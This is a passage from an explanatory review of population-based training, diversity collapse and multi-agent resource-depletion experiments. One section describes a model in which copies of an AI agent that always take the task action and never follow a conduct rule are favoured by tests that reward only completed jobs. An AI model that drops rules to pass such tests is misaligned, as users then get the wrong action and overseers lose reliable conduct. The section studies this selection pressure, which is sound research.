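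Their remedy, Faster Improvement Rate PBT, judges some members by how fast they improve. It assumes that if two networks have similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. One group of members competes on accuracy as usual and drifts towards low learning rates. In the other groups, a member's fitness depends on how quickly a copy of its weights improves when trained with another group's settings. A network like B can then survive because it improves quickly once its learning rate drops. The schedules found this way gave 76.5% accuracy, about the same as hand tuning. Each experiment with 50 networks took the equivalent of 200 days on one core of a specialised AI chip.

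### Why small populations suffer most

Jaderberg and colleagues found in 2017 that PBT works less well in small populations. On four Atari games, they compared PBT populations of different sizes with equal numbers of independent runs. With ten members, PBT scored lower than the independent runs in two games, including Amidar (1,511 against 1,742), though repeated runs varied by more than this gap. With 20 or more members, PBT scored higher in all four games, and with 80 it reached 9,001 in Ms. Pac-Man, against 6,506 for the independent runs. They explained that PBT is greedy and can get stuck on a mediocre solution if the population is too small to stay diverse.

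Copying can only reduce the number of family lines, since no unrelated network ever joins the population. The number falls even if the scores are pure noise. In that case, under the 20% rule, the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population of ten descend from different initial networks halves about every 12 rounds, compared with about every 93 rounds in a population of 80. The Atari runs lasted between 25 and 250 rounds, so a population of ten could lose most of its family lines by chance alone.

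### Selecting at several speeds

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) trace collapse to how often PBT selects, and they distinguish two kinds. In hyperparameter collapse, selection drives settings such as the learning rate to values that bring immediate gains but prevent further discovery. In diversity collapse, repeated copying fills the population with near-identical networks, whatever their settings. Less frequent selection slows both but leaves poorly performing members training for longer.

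Their method therefore uses several intervals at once. It divides 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps. When a group's turn comes, the program ranks its eight agents and treats them in pairs:

1. The top four agents train on unchanged.
2. The bottom two copy agents from the top two, as in ordinary PBT.
3. The program compares the fifth and sixth agents with the best agents in other groups and replaces them if the outsiders score higher.

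The replacement rule depends on whether the leading agent comes from the slower or the faster group. If it comes from the slower group, the faster group has probably been greedy, so the faster group's agent copies both the leader's weights and its settings. If it comes from the faster group, the slower group copies only the leader's weights and combines them with the settings of its own best agent. This lets slower groups benefit from quick progress without inheriting a learning rate that has fallen too far.

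Doulazmi and colleagues tested the method on five simulated bodies that learn to move, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant". The program could tune the learning rate and a setting that encourages varied actions. They compared the method with ordinary PBT and with random search, in which 32 agents train independently with random settings. The table gives the best agent's typical score over seven repetitions.

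| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | Several intervals, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

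Population-based training (PBT) did reasonably well after 50 million steps, but after a billion it trailed random search on four of the five tasks. On Walker2D, PBT was ahead at 50 million steps, so a short experiment would have favoured it. It then gained only 48 points over the next 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its own score. One PBT run on Humanoid stopped improving after 340 million steps. Agents in that task can get stuck running on one leg, for example, because they do much worse at first when they try to change their gait.

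To separate the two kinds of collapse, a further test gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights, so the hyperparameters could not collapse. PBT still sometimes earned less reward than independent runs. This is only indirect evidence of lost diversity, because the test compared rewards and not the agents' behaviour. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights alone beat independent runs, but PBT did worse when it also tuned the hyperparameters, which suggests hyperparameter collapse in those environments.

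Using one longer interval for the whole population also helped, and most of these slower versions beat random search. But the best interval depended on the task, at 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah, and nobody would know it in advance. Performance was worse when the groups exchanged nothing, or when slow groups copied settings from fast ones. The study did not include Faster Improvement Rate PBT, which has no public code.

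Other remedies restore variety or preserve old work. In *Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training*, Wan, Lu and colleagues (2022) let PBT choose among network architectures as well as settings. One or two architectures usually soon dominated the population of eight. When scores stopped improving, the program started a new generation with fresh architectures and trained them to imitate a top performer from the previous generation. This brings back variety in architecture more than in behaviour, because the new networks begin as imitators.

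Xu and colleagues' version of PBT for language models lets a failing member copy from saved earlier networks as well as current ones, so the population can return to a strong network it has lost. In one of their runs, the learning rate rose early and fell later, and members used two different training objectives throughout. PBT therefore risks short-sighted selection but does not always produce it.

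### Measuring how alike the members are

An obvious measure of diversity is the average distance between members' behaviours, but it can be misleading. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by the actions it takes in a sample of situations. They then give every pair of policies a similarity:

k = e^(−d²/2ℓ²)

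Here d is the distance between the two descriptions, and ℓ sets how far apart policies must be to count as different. Identical policies have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The similarities of all pairs form a square table, or matrix, and the diversity of the population is its determinant. For two members with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². In general, if each member is represented as an arrow, the determinant grows with the volume of the box that the arrows span. If two arrows are identical, the box is flat and the determinant is zero.

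*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours in a population. The next table compares the measures for populations of four agents, where each agent's behaviour is a single invented number and ℓ = 1.

| Behaviours of the four members | Average distance | Determinant | Vendi Score |
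|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 2.9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Average distance is higher for two pairs of clones than for four different members, so maximising it could waste half the population on duplicates. The determinant avoids this mistake, but it is zero both for two pairs of clones and for four identical members. The Vendi Score is different for all three populations, which makes it more useful for tracking a gradual loss of diversity.

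Any measure of behavioural diversity depends on which features are used to describe behaviour. Hedayatian and colleagues described language models' solutions to mathematics problems by features such as the share of computer code and the use of formatting. The models they trained to differ from one another differed mostly in presentation and hardly in strategy. Such a population could score well on diversity even if its members all failed on the same problems.

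### What diversity costs

A program can pursue diversity by adding it to the objective:

total reward of all members + λ × diversity

The weight λ is hard to choose. If it is too large, members abandon good behaviour merely to be different. Parker-Holder and colleagues saw this with an older method that rewards each member for its distance from the others. That method failed to learn four movement tasks in which good solutions are similar. Their own method, which switches λ between 0 and 0.5 depending on which value has recently been raising rewards, lost little on these tasks.

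Diversity helps when the best solution looks bad at first. In one experiment, a wall separated an agent from its goal. Going straight ahead earned about −800, while going around the wall earned less at first but eventually more than −600. Populations of five agents trained with a determinant-based diversity term got around the wall in all ten runs. Neither a distance-based method nor a method without a diversity term got past it. On a humanoid task, five agents trained with the diversity term reached a median best score of 6,091, against 5,654 without it, but they took longer to train.

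Hedayatian and colleagues found a similar balance with a method that pushes policies apart when they behave alike. In the Atari game Seaquest, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. With this method, some policies moved into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best one operated just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy. In simulated movement tasks, the method reduced the average score because some policies moved with slower gaits, but the best policies still scored close to the best independently trained ones.

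In populations of five language models, increasing diversity lowered members' accuracy by about one percentage point. In one model family, accuracy fell from 42.3% to 41.3% while diversity, measured by the Vendi Score, rose from 1.04 to 1.85. In another, accuracy fell from 56.0% to 55.0% while the Vendi Score rose from 1.03 to 2.57. The low initial Vendi Scores came from models that trained independently, without copying one another. Preventing copying is therefore not enough to keep a population diverse if every member learns from the same reward.

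A population with low diversity can still perform well. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compared three population methods on 11 tasks. A PBT population of eight was the least diverse on six of them, including the tasks where, after training on something new, it kept more of its earlier performance than any other reinforcement-learning method.

### When sameness is fatal

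A population can do well while its members are alike and then die out in a single event. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model this in *Alignment by Socialization* with a lineage, meaning all the copies of one AI agent. In each generation, every copy chooses between a task action, which completes a job, and a conduct action, which follows a rule. For example, an assistant asked to share a document can send it or withhold it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

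Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%. A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80% of the time, while one that chooses it with 80% probability succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. But if every copy always chooses the task, the lineage ends in the first generation that rewards conduct, which on average is the fifth.

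To find the best split, let f be the share of copies that choose the task. The lineage multiplies by m·f when the environment rewards the task and by m·(1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Over a long run of T generations, it therefore multiplies by about

(m·f)^(0.8T) · (m·(1 − f))^(0.2T)

Taking the logarithm and dividing by T gives the growth rate per generation:

G(f) = log m + 0.8·log f + 0.2·log(1 − f)

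The slope of G, 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), is positive when f is below 0.8 and negative when it is above, so the lineage grows fastest when 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct. In general, the best split matches how often the environment rewards each action. The results for m = 2 are below.

| Share choosing the task | Success rate per copy | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
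| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.16 |
| 99% | 79.4% | × 0.79 |
| 100% | 80% | extinct at the first exception |

The success rate per copy keeps rising down the table, but growth peaks at 80% and then falls. The average size of lineages doesn't show their risk of extinction. After ten generations, lineages that always choose the task average 110 times their original size, but 89% of them are extinct. The average comes entirely from the lucky 11% that have grown 1,024-fold.

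The 80/20 split is best for the lineage's growth, but people who use the copies get the wrong action 32% of the time instead of 20%.

Selection in one environment can produce the uniformity that kills a lineage in another. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, a lineage that always chooses the task grows fastest. After ten generations there, an 80/20 lineage that started at the same size is 11% as large as the uniform one. If the uniform lineage then moves to an environment that sometimes rewards conduct, it dies out in the first generation that does so. Selection likewise made the yeast populations described earlier fragile before heavier dilution killed most of them.

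In the strict sense, evolutionary suicide occurs when selection drives a viable population across an extinction boundary, and neither mechanism does this. A uniform PBT population keeps all its members and may still earn a high reward, but it has lost the chance of a higher one. The uniform lineage does die out, but it does so because the environment rewards a different action, and its copies did not cause that. When both kinds of generation occur from the start, selection among lineages eliminates the uniform ones and favours the 80/20 split.

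The result assumes that the environment picks the rewarded action anew in each generation, with fixed probabilities that do not depend on what the copies do, so it leaves out any damage the copies do to their own environment. It also assumes a lineage so large that exactly 80% of copies choose the task. In a lineage of five copies that each choose the task with 80% probability, all five choose it 33% of the time, and a generation that rewards conduct would then wipe out the lineage.

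The assumption that a wrong choice leaves no copies matters just as much. If wrong choices left some copies, the same calculation would give a best share above 80%. If they left at least a quarter as many copies as right choices, it would be best to always choose the task.

Finally, the benefit of hedging depends on copies facing the same state. If each copy's state were drawn independently, about 80% of a uniform lineage would succeed in every generation, and always choosing the task would be best. If all copies share a state in half of the generations, the best share of copies choosing the task is 88%. Brennan and colleagues give the example of customers who each judge their own copy, which creates no need to hedge. The need arises when an operator applies one test to every copy and deletes all that fail.

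## Do learning agents exhaust a shared resource when their number is fixed?

Learning agents usually exhaust a shared resource if each pursues its own reward, unless the group is very small or some agents can keep others away. This happens even without selection, when agents only learn and never copy one another. In most of these experiments, however, the simulation refills the resource at the start of every episode, so only the agents' behaviour carries over.

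### Twelve agents in one orchard

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the orchard game that later became Harvest. Agents walk around a grid and earn reward by picking apples. The chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples are within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
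|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

A patch with few apples therefore recovers slowly, and an empty patch never recovers. A single apple can restore a patch if the agents leave it alone for long enough, whereas in the consumer-resource model a sparse resource died out even without consumers.

Each agent sees only the area around it and trains its own network by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. Nothing copies successful agents or removes unsuccessful ones. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the orchard returns to its initial state. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit gives the shooter no direct reward and uses time it could have spent picking.

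Perolat and colleagues tracked four quantities, because a single agent's reward says little about the state of the group:

- Efficiency is the total number of apples the group picks per step.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents pick their apples. Steady picking throughout an episode gives about 500, while steady picking that empties the orchard halfway through gives about 250.
- Equality is 1 − Σ|R_i − R_j| / (2N·ΣR_i), where R_i is agent i's total reward, N is the number of agents and the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs. It equals 1 if all agents earn the same. For two agents with 30 and 10 apples, it is 0.75.
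- Peace is the average number of agents not in time-out.

### Better pickers, fewer apples

Training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, "naivety". The agents began by moving at random and picking whatever apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's harvest was close to the highest it reached in training. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches and to stop firing the beam, since firing it seemed to bring them no benefit.

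The "tragedy" lasted from about episode 900 to episode 1,500. By then the agents had all learned to pick apples so fast that they stripped the orchard about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they acted at random.

In the third phase, "maturity", the harvest recovered. Once apples were scarce, an agent gained by knocking out a rival with the beam and taking the apples the rival would have picked. Agents used the beam more and more, eventually even when apples were abundant. With fewer agents picking at any moment, the stock lasted the whole episode, and the harvest rose slightly above its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

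The recovery came from a fall in the number of active harvesters, not from restraint. The population size was fixed, but the beam could still reduce how many members were harvesting. Starvation has much the same effect in the consumer-resource model, where a fall in the number of consumers can save the resource.

A lone agent did learn to harvest sustainably on a smaller map. A Q-learning agent can therefore learn that leaving apples brings more reward, at least when it is the one that picks them later.

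### What the power to exclude changed

In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It learned to guard a territory, kept the apples there well stocked and earned more than the others, which stripped most of the rest of the map. By keeping the others out, it had turned part of the commons into private property, so it bore the loss from any overpicking there.

Walls made it easier for agents to exclude each other and made incomes less equal. On maps divided into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. Its lead eventually faded when all regions were equally productive, but lasted when one region had denser, faster-growing apples. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

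The fighting also did not settle at the level that was best for the group. After 3,000 episodes of another experiment, an agent earned more by using the beam whatever the others did. Self-interest therefore led all of them to use it, even though the average reward was highest when seven agents did not.

### Later experiments repeat the tragedy but not the recovery

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten independent Q-learners in a re-creation of Harvest with a time-out beam. Without any further mechanism, the average return per agent peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The average time of picking fell from about step 480 to step 260. These changes match the first two phases of the 2017 experiment, but the third phase did not appear, although training continued beyond 5,000 episodes. One possible reason, which no experiment has tested, is that Wu and Silva's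 agents see only five squares in each direction. The earlier agents saw twenty squares ahead, which may have made territory easier to defend.

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that learn from their own rewards with agents that all learn from the group's reward. It uses three orchards: an open one, one with two single-entrance rooms, and one whose rooms have two entrances and so need two guards.

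| Orchard | Return, own reward | Return, group reward | Apples left, own reward | Apples left, group reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| One entrance per room | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Two entrances per room | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Counts of the remaining apples show that almost none were left when returns were low. Agents in the rooms could use a beam against intruders, but those that learned from their own rewards still did badly. Apples also grow back more slowly in this version than in the 2017 game. A site with one apple nearby has a 0.1% chance per step of growing a new one, a tenth of the earlier chance, so the orchard takes longer to recover from overharvesting.

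Guo and colleagues' training curves come from a version in which one network controls every agent. Because all agents share the same weights, a greedy type cannot spread at the expense of a restrained one. The gap between individual and group reward appears in this version too, so the learning objective alone is enough to cause the damage.

Group size also affects whether agents exhaust the resource. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, started with one agent in an orchard of six patches and added others one at a time, training them for 9,000 episodes at each stage. The harvest stayed good in all five repetitions with two to four agents, but collapsed with five to seven. Willis and colleagues explain that each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it does, as in the earlier example of policies that harvest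 in groups.

Overcrowding alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, even though more agents pick more apples. Willis and colleagues continued to train the seven agents while each gave the others a growing share of its reward. The group's total averaged 295 apples per episode when each agent kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. The orchard could therefore support seven agents, and agents trained to the point of stripping it could still learn to stop once their incentives changed.

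The two studies differ on whether an agent gains by overpicking when the others hold back. In Willis and colleagues' orchard, it gains however many others hold back. In Guo and colleagues' orchards, an agent does better to hold back if everyone else does, and gains by overpicking only once some others overpick. One overpicking agent is enough to severely damage their open orchard, which probably leaves too little for that agent too. Restraint might therefore last if a group reached it, but agents that learned from their own rewards did not reach it.

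### Evolving what agents find rewarding

None of these experiments includes selection between agents. Wang and colleagues added it with the PBT set-up described earlier, in which 50 agents play Harvest and Cleanup in groups of five. They also let selection change what the agents learned from. Each agent's reward during training was the sum of two parts:

total reward = apples and fines + internal reward

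Agents in these games can fine one another, in which case the sender loses 1 and the target loses 50. A tiny neural network computed the internal reward from each player's recent earnings. Depending on the network's weights, an agent could gain from others' success or lose from being ahead of them. PBT changed the weights in steps of 0.1 and copied them along with the policies.

Agents were selected by fitness, a moving average of their apples minus their fines in which each new episode had a weight of one thousandth. Internal rewards did not count towards fitness, so an internal reward could spread only if it led to behaviour that scored well in the game.

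Wang and colleagues tried grouping agents at random and by how cooperative they had recently been. For the second method, they ranked the agents by cooperativeness and put neighbours in the ranking together. They measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far its return was below the average of all players.

In a third arrangement, the internal-reward networks formed a separate population. Each episode paired one of them with five randomly chosen policies, so all five players had the same internal reward. PBT ranked the policies by their individual returns, as before, but ranked the reward networks by the group's total return.

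| Internal reward | Grouping | Total return in Cleanup | Total return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0 | about 400 |
| None | like with like | no better | no better |
| One per agent | random | no better | moderately higher |
| One per agent | like with like | level with a hand-designed reward | level with a hand-designed reward |
| One shared by the group | random | level with a hand-designed reward | level with a hand-designed reward |

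The hand-designed reward came from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). It falls when others earn more than the agent does (a simple form of envy) or less (a simple form of guilt). PBT matched this design without anyone specifying in advance how much an agent should weight the others' rewards.

An example with invented numbers shows why the grouping mattered. Suppose a considerate internal reward makes an agent pick 10 fewer apples per episode, which leaves 5 more for each of the other four players, so the group gains 10. Under random grouping, considerate agents and other agents have equally considerate co-players on average, so a considerate agent collects about 10 fewer apples than the others and PBT replaces it. If considerate agents are grouped only with each other, each loses 10 apples and gains 20, so it ranks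 above the others. If all five players share the considerate reward, the group's total rises by 50, and PBT favours the network that produced that reward.

The successful version used rewards that players had already received. A version that used predictions of their future rewards performed worse and was less stable, probably because the agents first had to learn to predict well. In Harvest, agents with the predictive version or with individual internal rewards also fined one another more, so a low return in this game can come from fines as well as from too few apples.

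Both routes to cooperation rely on information that a real system might lack. The program that sorted the agents measured their cooperativeness directly from their behaviour or scores, so no agent could fake it. The internal rewards required every agent to know exactly what the others had earned.

### Did learning or selection do the damage?

Learning alone was enough to cause the damage in both Cleanup and Harvest. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five ordinary learners in these games without copying any of them, and these groups also failed to find outcomes that were good for the group. The results of Wang and colleagues' plain PBT agents were therefore similar to those of learning alone. PBT also did not act until an agent had trained for four million steps (4,000 episodes), so agents had plenty of time to learn selfish habits.

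The row of the table with like-with-like grouping but no internal reward supports this reading. Grouping gave cooperative agents more cooperative partners, which made selection more favourable to them, but returns did not improve. This is probably because each agent kept learning from its own apples between copies, which removed whatever cooperation selection had preserved.

Selection on individual returns did a different kind of harm by preventing the evolution of internal rewards that could have led agents to cooperate. Wang and colleagues found that when agents had individual internal rewards and were grouped at random, those rewards tended to become selfish. Cooperation required both an internal reward that changed what the agents learned and a form of selection that did not penalise the agents carrying it.

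Whether copying also deepens the depletion remains unknown without a comparison of the same agents in the same orchard with and without PBT.

### What the resets hide

None of the orchard experiments shows evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, because no population dies out. In Harvest, returns stay low from one episode to the next, but the bare patches last only until the episode ends. In Cleanup, each episode begins with no apples, so a group with a return of zero has failed to create a resource rather than destroyed one.

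Resets also made the recovery in the 2017 study possible. During the "tragedy" phase, the simulation refilled the orchard about 600 times, which gave the agents the chance to learn that using the beam increased their reward. Without resets, no apples could have grown back after the agents first stripped the orchard completely, and there would have been no reward left to learn from. The "maturity" phase is therefore poor evidence that learners would rescue a real fishery after destroying it.

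Refilling the resource between episodes remains normal practice. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) returns its plants and agents to initial conditions after each episode and describes this episodic structure as necessary for training. *REVERSAL-BENCH* reports that robots learning without resets get permanently stuck more often as irreversible states become more severe. It compares each task with a reversible version of the same shape to separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of difficulty.

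Wang, Hua and Liu (2026), in *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback*, modelled a fixed population of learners whose environment never resets. The agents, typically 1,000 of them, repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect with their neighbours in a network. The shared resource n lies between 0 and 1 and changes after each round by

Δn = (1/ε)·n(1 − n)·(θx − (1 − x))

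Here x is the average probability of cooperating, θ is how strongly cooperation restores the resource and ε is how slowly the resource responds. If a change would take n below 0, the model sets n to 0. After that, n stays at 0 because every later change is multiplied by n.

With θ = 2, the resource grows only if x is above one third. Suppose the resource level n starts at 0.5 and x at 0.2. If ε = 10, n drops to 0.49 in the first round, and the agents have many more rounds to change their behaviour. If ε = 0.1, the same behaviour would lower n by 1, so the resource is gone after one round.

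Wang, Hua and Liu tested this in a game where scarcity makes cooperation more profitable. With ε = 0.1, the resource vanished in the first round, and the agents learned to cooperate too late to restore it. With ε at 2 or more, the resource settled at an intermediate level. The incentives were the same in both cases, so the resource was lost because the agents learned too slowly for the environment.

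They also examined the reverse case, in which scarcity makes defection more profitable. Populations that began with little cooperation and few resources drifted towards depletion even when the resource responded slowly, while populations with a better start reached abundance and high cooperation. This is closer to a biological tipping point because the starting state determines the outcome. But the model has no births, deaths or copying, so the permanent loss it shows comes from learning, not selection.

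## What happens when simulated agents can reproduce, die and change their environment for good?

Some of these populations die out and others last for millions of steps, but evolution has seldom been shown to cause a crash. Agents can multiply until food runs short, even if their behavior stays the same. They can also learn during their lives to take more than the environment can replace. A crash is evolutionary suicide only if heavier harvesters leave more offspring and their spread ruins the population. Separating these causes requires control runs, for example runs in which every newborn gets the same fixed network.

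### A million steps without a reset

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) turned the orchard game into one continuous world on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. Neither the map nor the population resets during a run of one million steps. Hamon and colleagues describe the population as thousands of agents, although their listed settings cap it at 1,000 alive at once. A small neural network controls each agent. The network's weights stay fixed for the agent's life, but it has a memory, so the agent can react to what it has recently seen.

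Reproduction depends on an agent's energy, not on a reward or ranking. An agent starts with 3 units of energy, loses 0.025 per step and gains 1 from each item of food, so it must eat about once every 40 steps to maintain its energy. If its energy stays above a threshold for 140 steps, it produces a child with a slightly mutated copy of its network. It dies if its energy stays too low for 200 steps or it reaches the age of 650 steps.

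Food grows mainly next to other food, with a chance of up to 0.2% per step. It can also appear on any cell, with a chance of 0.005% per step. Even a bare map therefore produces about four items per step, enough to feed 160 agents if they found every item. Because food can always return, only the extinction of the agents is permanent.

Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to exponential growth of food and population, and their settings make that plausible. If all 330 founders found enough food, the population would double every 140 steps and reach the cap at the second round of births. Overshoot of this kind needs no change in behaviour. Selection may also have contributed by favouring agents that were better at finding food. No control run separates the two effects, but population growth alone is the more likely cause.

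Three in five is also a poor estimate of how often such worlds collapse, because Hamon and colleagues had to tune the settings to find a stable environment. Other researchers build stability into the rules. In *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), living costs are normal up to a population of 800 and then rise steeply, to about 86 times the normal level at 2,000. Ge and Cheng chose these values in trial runs to keep small populations viable and penalize crowding, so survival under such rules partly reflects the tuning.

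### Did the survivors evolve restraint?

Hamon and colleagues analysed in detail one run in which the population survived. Food was plentiful at first, and most agents travelled fast and ate whatever they met. The population grew and stripped most of the map of food, leaving a few dense patches, mainly in the corners. From about step 200,000, more agents stayed beside a patch, ate occasionally and let the food around them spread. These stationary foragers and the travellers coexisted for the rest of the run.

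To test whether individuals adjusted their greed, the researchers took 50 agents from the end of the run and placed each alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. They counted how often an agent that could see food ate some within 20 steps. Nine of the 50 were significantly less greedy when food was abundant than when it was scarce. Chance alone would produce two or three such results at the significance level they used.

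This adjustment protects a rich patch, where food spreads quickly, but not a poor one. An agent that eats more eagerly as food runs out could speed up the loss. When the researchers let the agents reproduce in the test worlds, each agent ate more as newcomers appeared, although the group later slowed down again.

The other surviving run suggests that a population can survive without restraint. Its agents stripped the map of all its patches, and almost all of them were travellers that lived on food that appeared at random. Starvation can keep numbers low enough for such a population to persist, as it did for the consumers in the biological model. The detailed run is therefore only one example of sustainable foraging evolving after near-exhaustion, and does not show that evolution usually leads to it.

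### Extinction without greed

A population can also lose its food supply by leaving it where no agent can reach it. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, simulated up to about 65,000 agents, again without rewards or resets. Each agent needs water, energy and biomass, the material that makes up its body. The total amount of biomass is fixed, and when an agent dies, its biomass stays where the agent died.

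In a world with a sea and a beach, agents that wandered onto dry land often failed to find their way back and died there. In one run on a 256 by 256 grid, these deaths nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land by step 50,000. Too little biomass then remained in the water to support a large population, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

On grids of this size, all four populations died out when agents had no sense of direction, and all four survived when agents had a built-in compass. Some agents evolved the ability to walk inland, collect biomass and return to the water, and they recovered much of what earlier agents had stranded.

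Bejjani and colleagues then ran 192 simulations on two sizes of beach world, and 135 ended in extinction. The extinction rate was about 25 times higher on the 128 by 128 grids than on the 512 by 512 grids. A small population is more likely to reach zero by chance, and it produces fewer mutants that might avert extinction.

Poor navigation caused the crash in the sea-and-beach run, as the agents' own deaths moved the resource out of reach. Selection favoured agents that could bring the biomass back, rather than pushing the population towards extinction, but in many runs such agents did not appear in time.

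### Learners with only one life

Agents that learn can exhaust a resource even if they never reproduce. In *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem*, Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis (2024) gave agents a single lifetime to learn how to use a pasture. The pasture starts with 500 units per agent and grows by 0.5% per step. An agent uses 2 units of energy per step to stay alive and can gather up to 5. A greedy agent always gathers, while a moderate one gathers only when its energy falls below 50.

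At 500 units, the pasture grows by 2.5 units per step, more than a moderate agent needs. A lone greedy agent empties it in about 139 steps. The agent can save itself by becoming moderate as late as about step 100, because it has stored enough energy to wait while the pasture regrows. If it switches much later, it must eat again before the pasture is back to 400 units, the level at which growth covers its needs.

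Payne and colleagues tested two learning methods, running each condition 30 times. In the first, every agent keeps 30 small networks and repeatedly replaces the least successful with a mutated mixture of two better ones. This resembles evolution, but the competing networks all belong to the same agent, and no agent has offspring. The second is a form of Q-learning. Both methods reward an agent for having more energy, which encourages hoarding.

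Lone agents with evolving networks quickly became greedy, emptied the pasture and died. Most lone Q-learners did the same, but about five of the 30 (16%) survived all 1,000 steps because they didn't learn to be greedy. With so few runs, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. In groups of ten, every agent died under either method.

A memory of the last 25 observations helped lone agents much more than it helped groups. Many lone agents with this memory detected the decline and reduced their harvest in time. In groups of ten with evolving networks and memory, agents lasted the full 3,000 steps in only 14% of runs.

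Learning clearly caused these crashes. The agents could not multiply, and in separate runs a lone agent fixed to the moderate strategy kept the pasture alive. The lone agents that failed had no rivals, so competition cannot explain their failure. They learned from immediate reward and discovered the consequences too late. An agent in an earlier experiment became moderate, but only after dying in several episodes and restarting with a fresh pasture. For the groups with memory, competition for the pasture was a further obstacle.

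### Inheriting how to learn

Learning and natural selection can also operate together. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, combined Q-learning with births, deaths and adaptive dynamics. Their agents play a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides whether to pay 1 towards a benefit that everyone shares. The payoff is

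payoff = f(number of contributors) − own contribution

With f(x) = 0.9x, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.9, a loss of 0.1. But in a group of five, the same contribution brings the group 4.5 in total.

The evolving trait is the temperature T, which sets how much an agent explores. An agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is its current estimate of the action's value. If it estimates one action's value at 1 and the other's at 0, it chooses the better one 88% of the time at T = 0.5 and 73% of the time at T = 1. At very high temperatures, it chooses almost at random.

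Each agent has a fixed chance of dying in every round. When one dies, another agent's offspring takes its place, and agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be the parent. The child inherits its parent's temperature but, unlike a copy in PBT, not its learned strategy.

To predict the direction of evolution, Mintz and Fu let one mutant learn in a group of residents until behaviour settled. They defined invasion fitness as the mutant's payoff minus what a resident earns among other residents. Depending on f, selection raised the temperature, lowered it or held it at an intermediate value. Learning also produced some surprising cooperation without selection. In one setting with f(x) = 0.9x and no deaths, agents contributed about 85% of the time, although contributing always slightly reduced their payoff.

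This model shows how selection can change the way agents learn, but its population size is fixed, as in PBT, so the agents cannot go extinct. They also cannot exhaust a resource, because the benefit depends only on the current round.

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulates prey and predators that inherit how rewarding they find food, movement and the sight of other animals. Each newborn then learns its behaviour from scratch through reinforcement learning. Population sizes can fall in this simulation, and in one of six runs with the widest-mouthed predators, the predators died out.

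Evolution, learning or bad luck could explain this single extinction. Predator populations averaged only about 20 in the runs without an extinction, so a few unlucky deaths could have contributed. The prey's food reappeared at a steady rate in random locations, so overeating could not permanently destroy it.

### A predator that has to hold back

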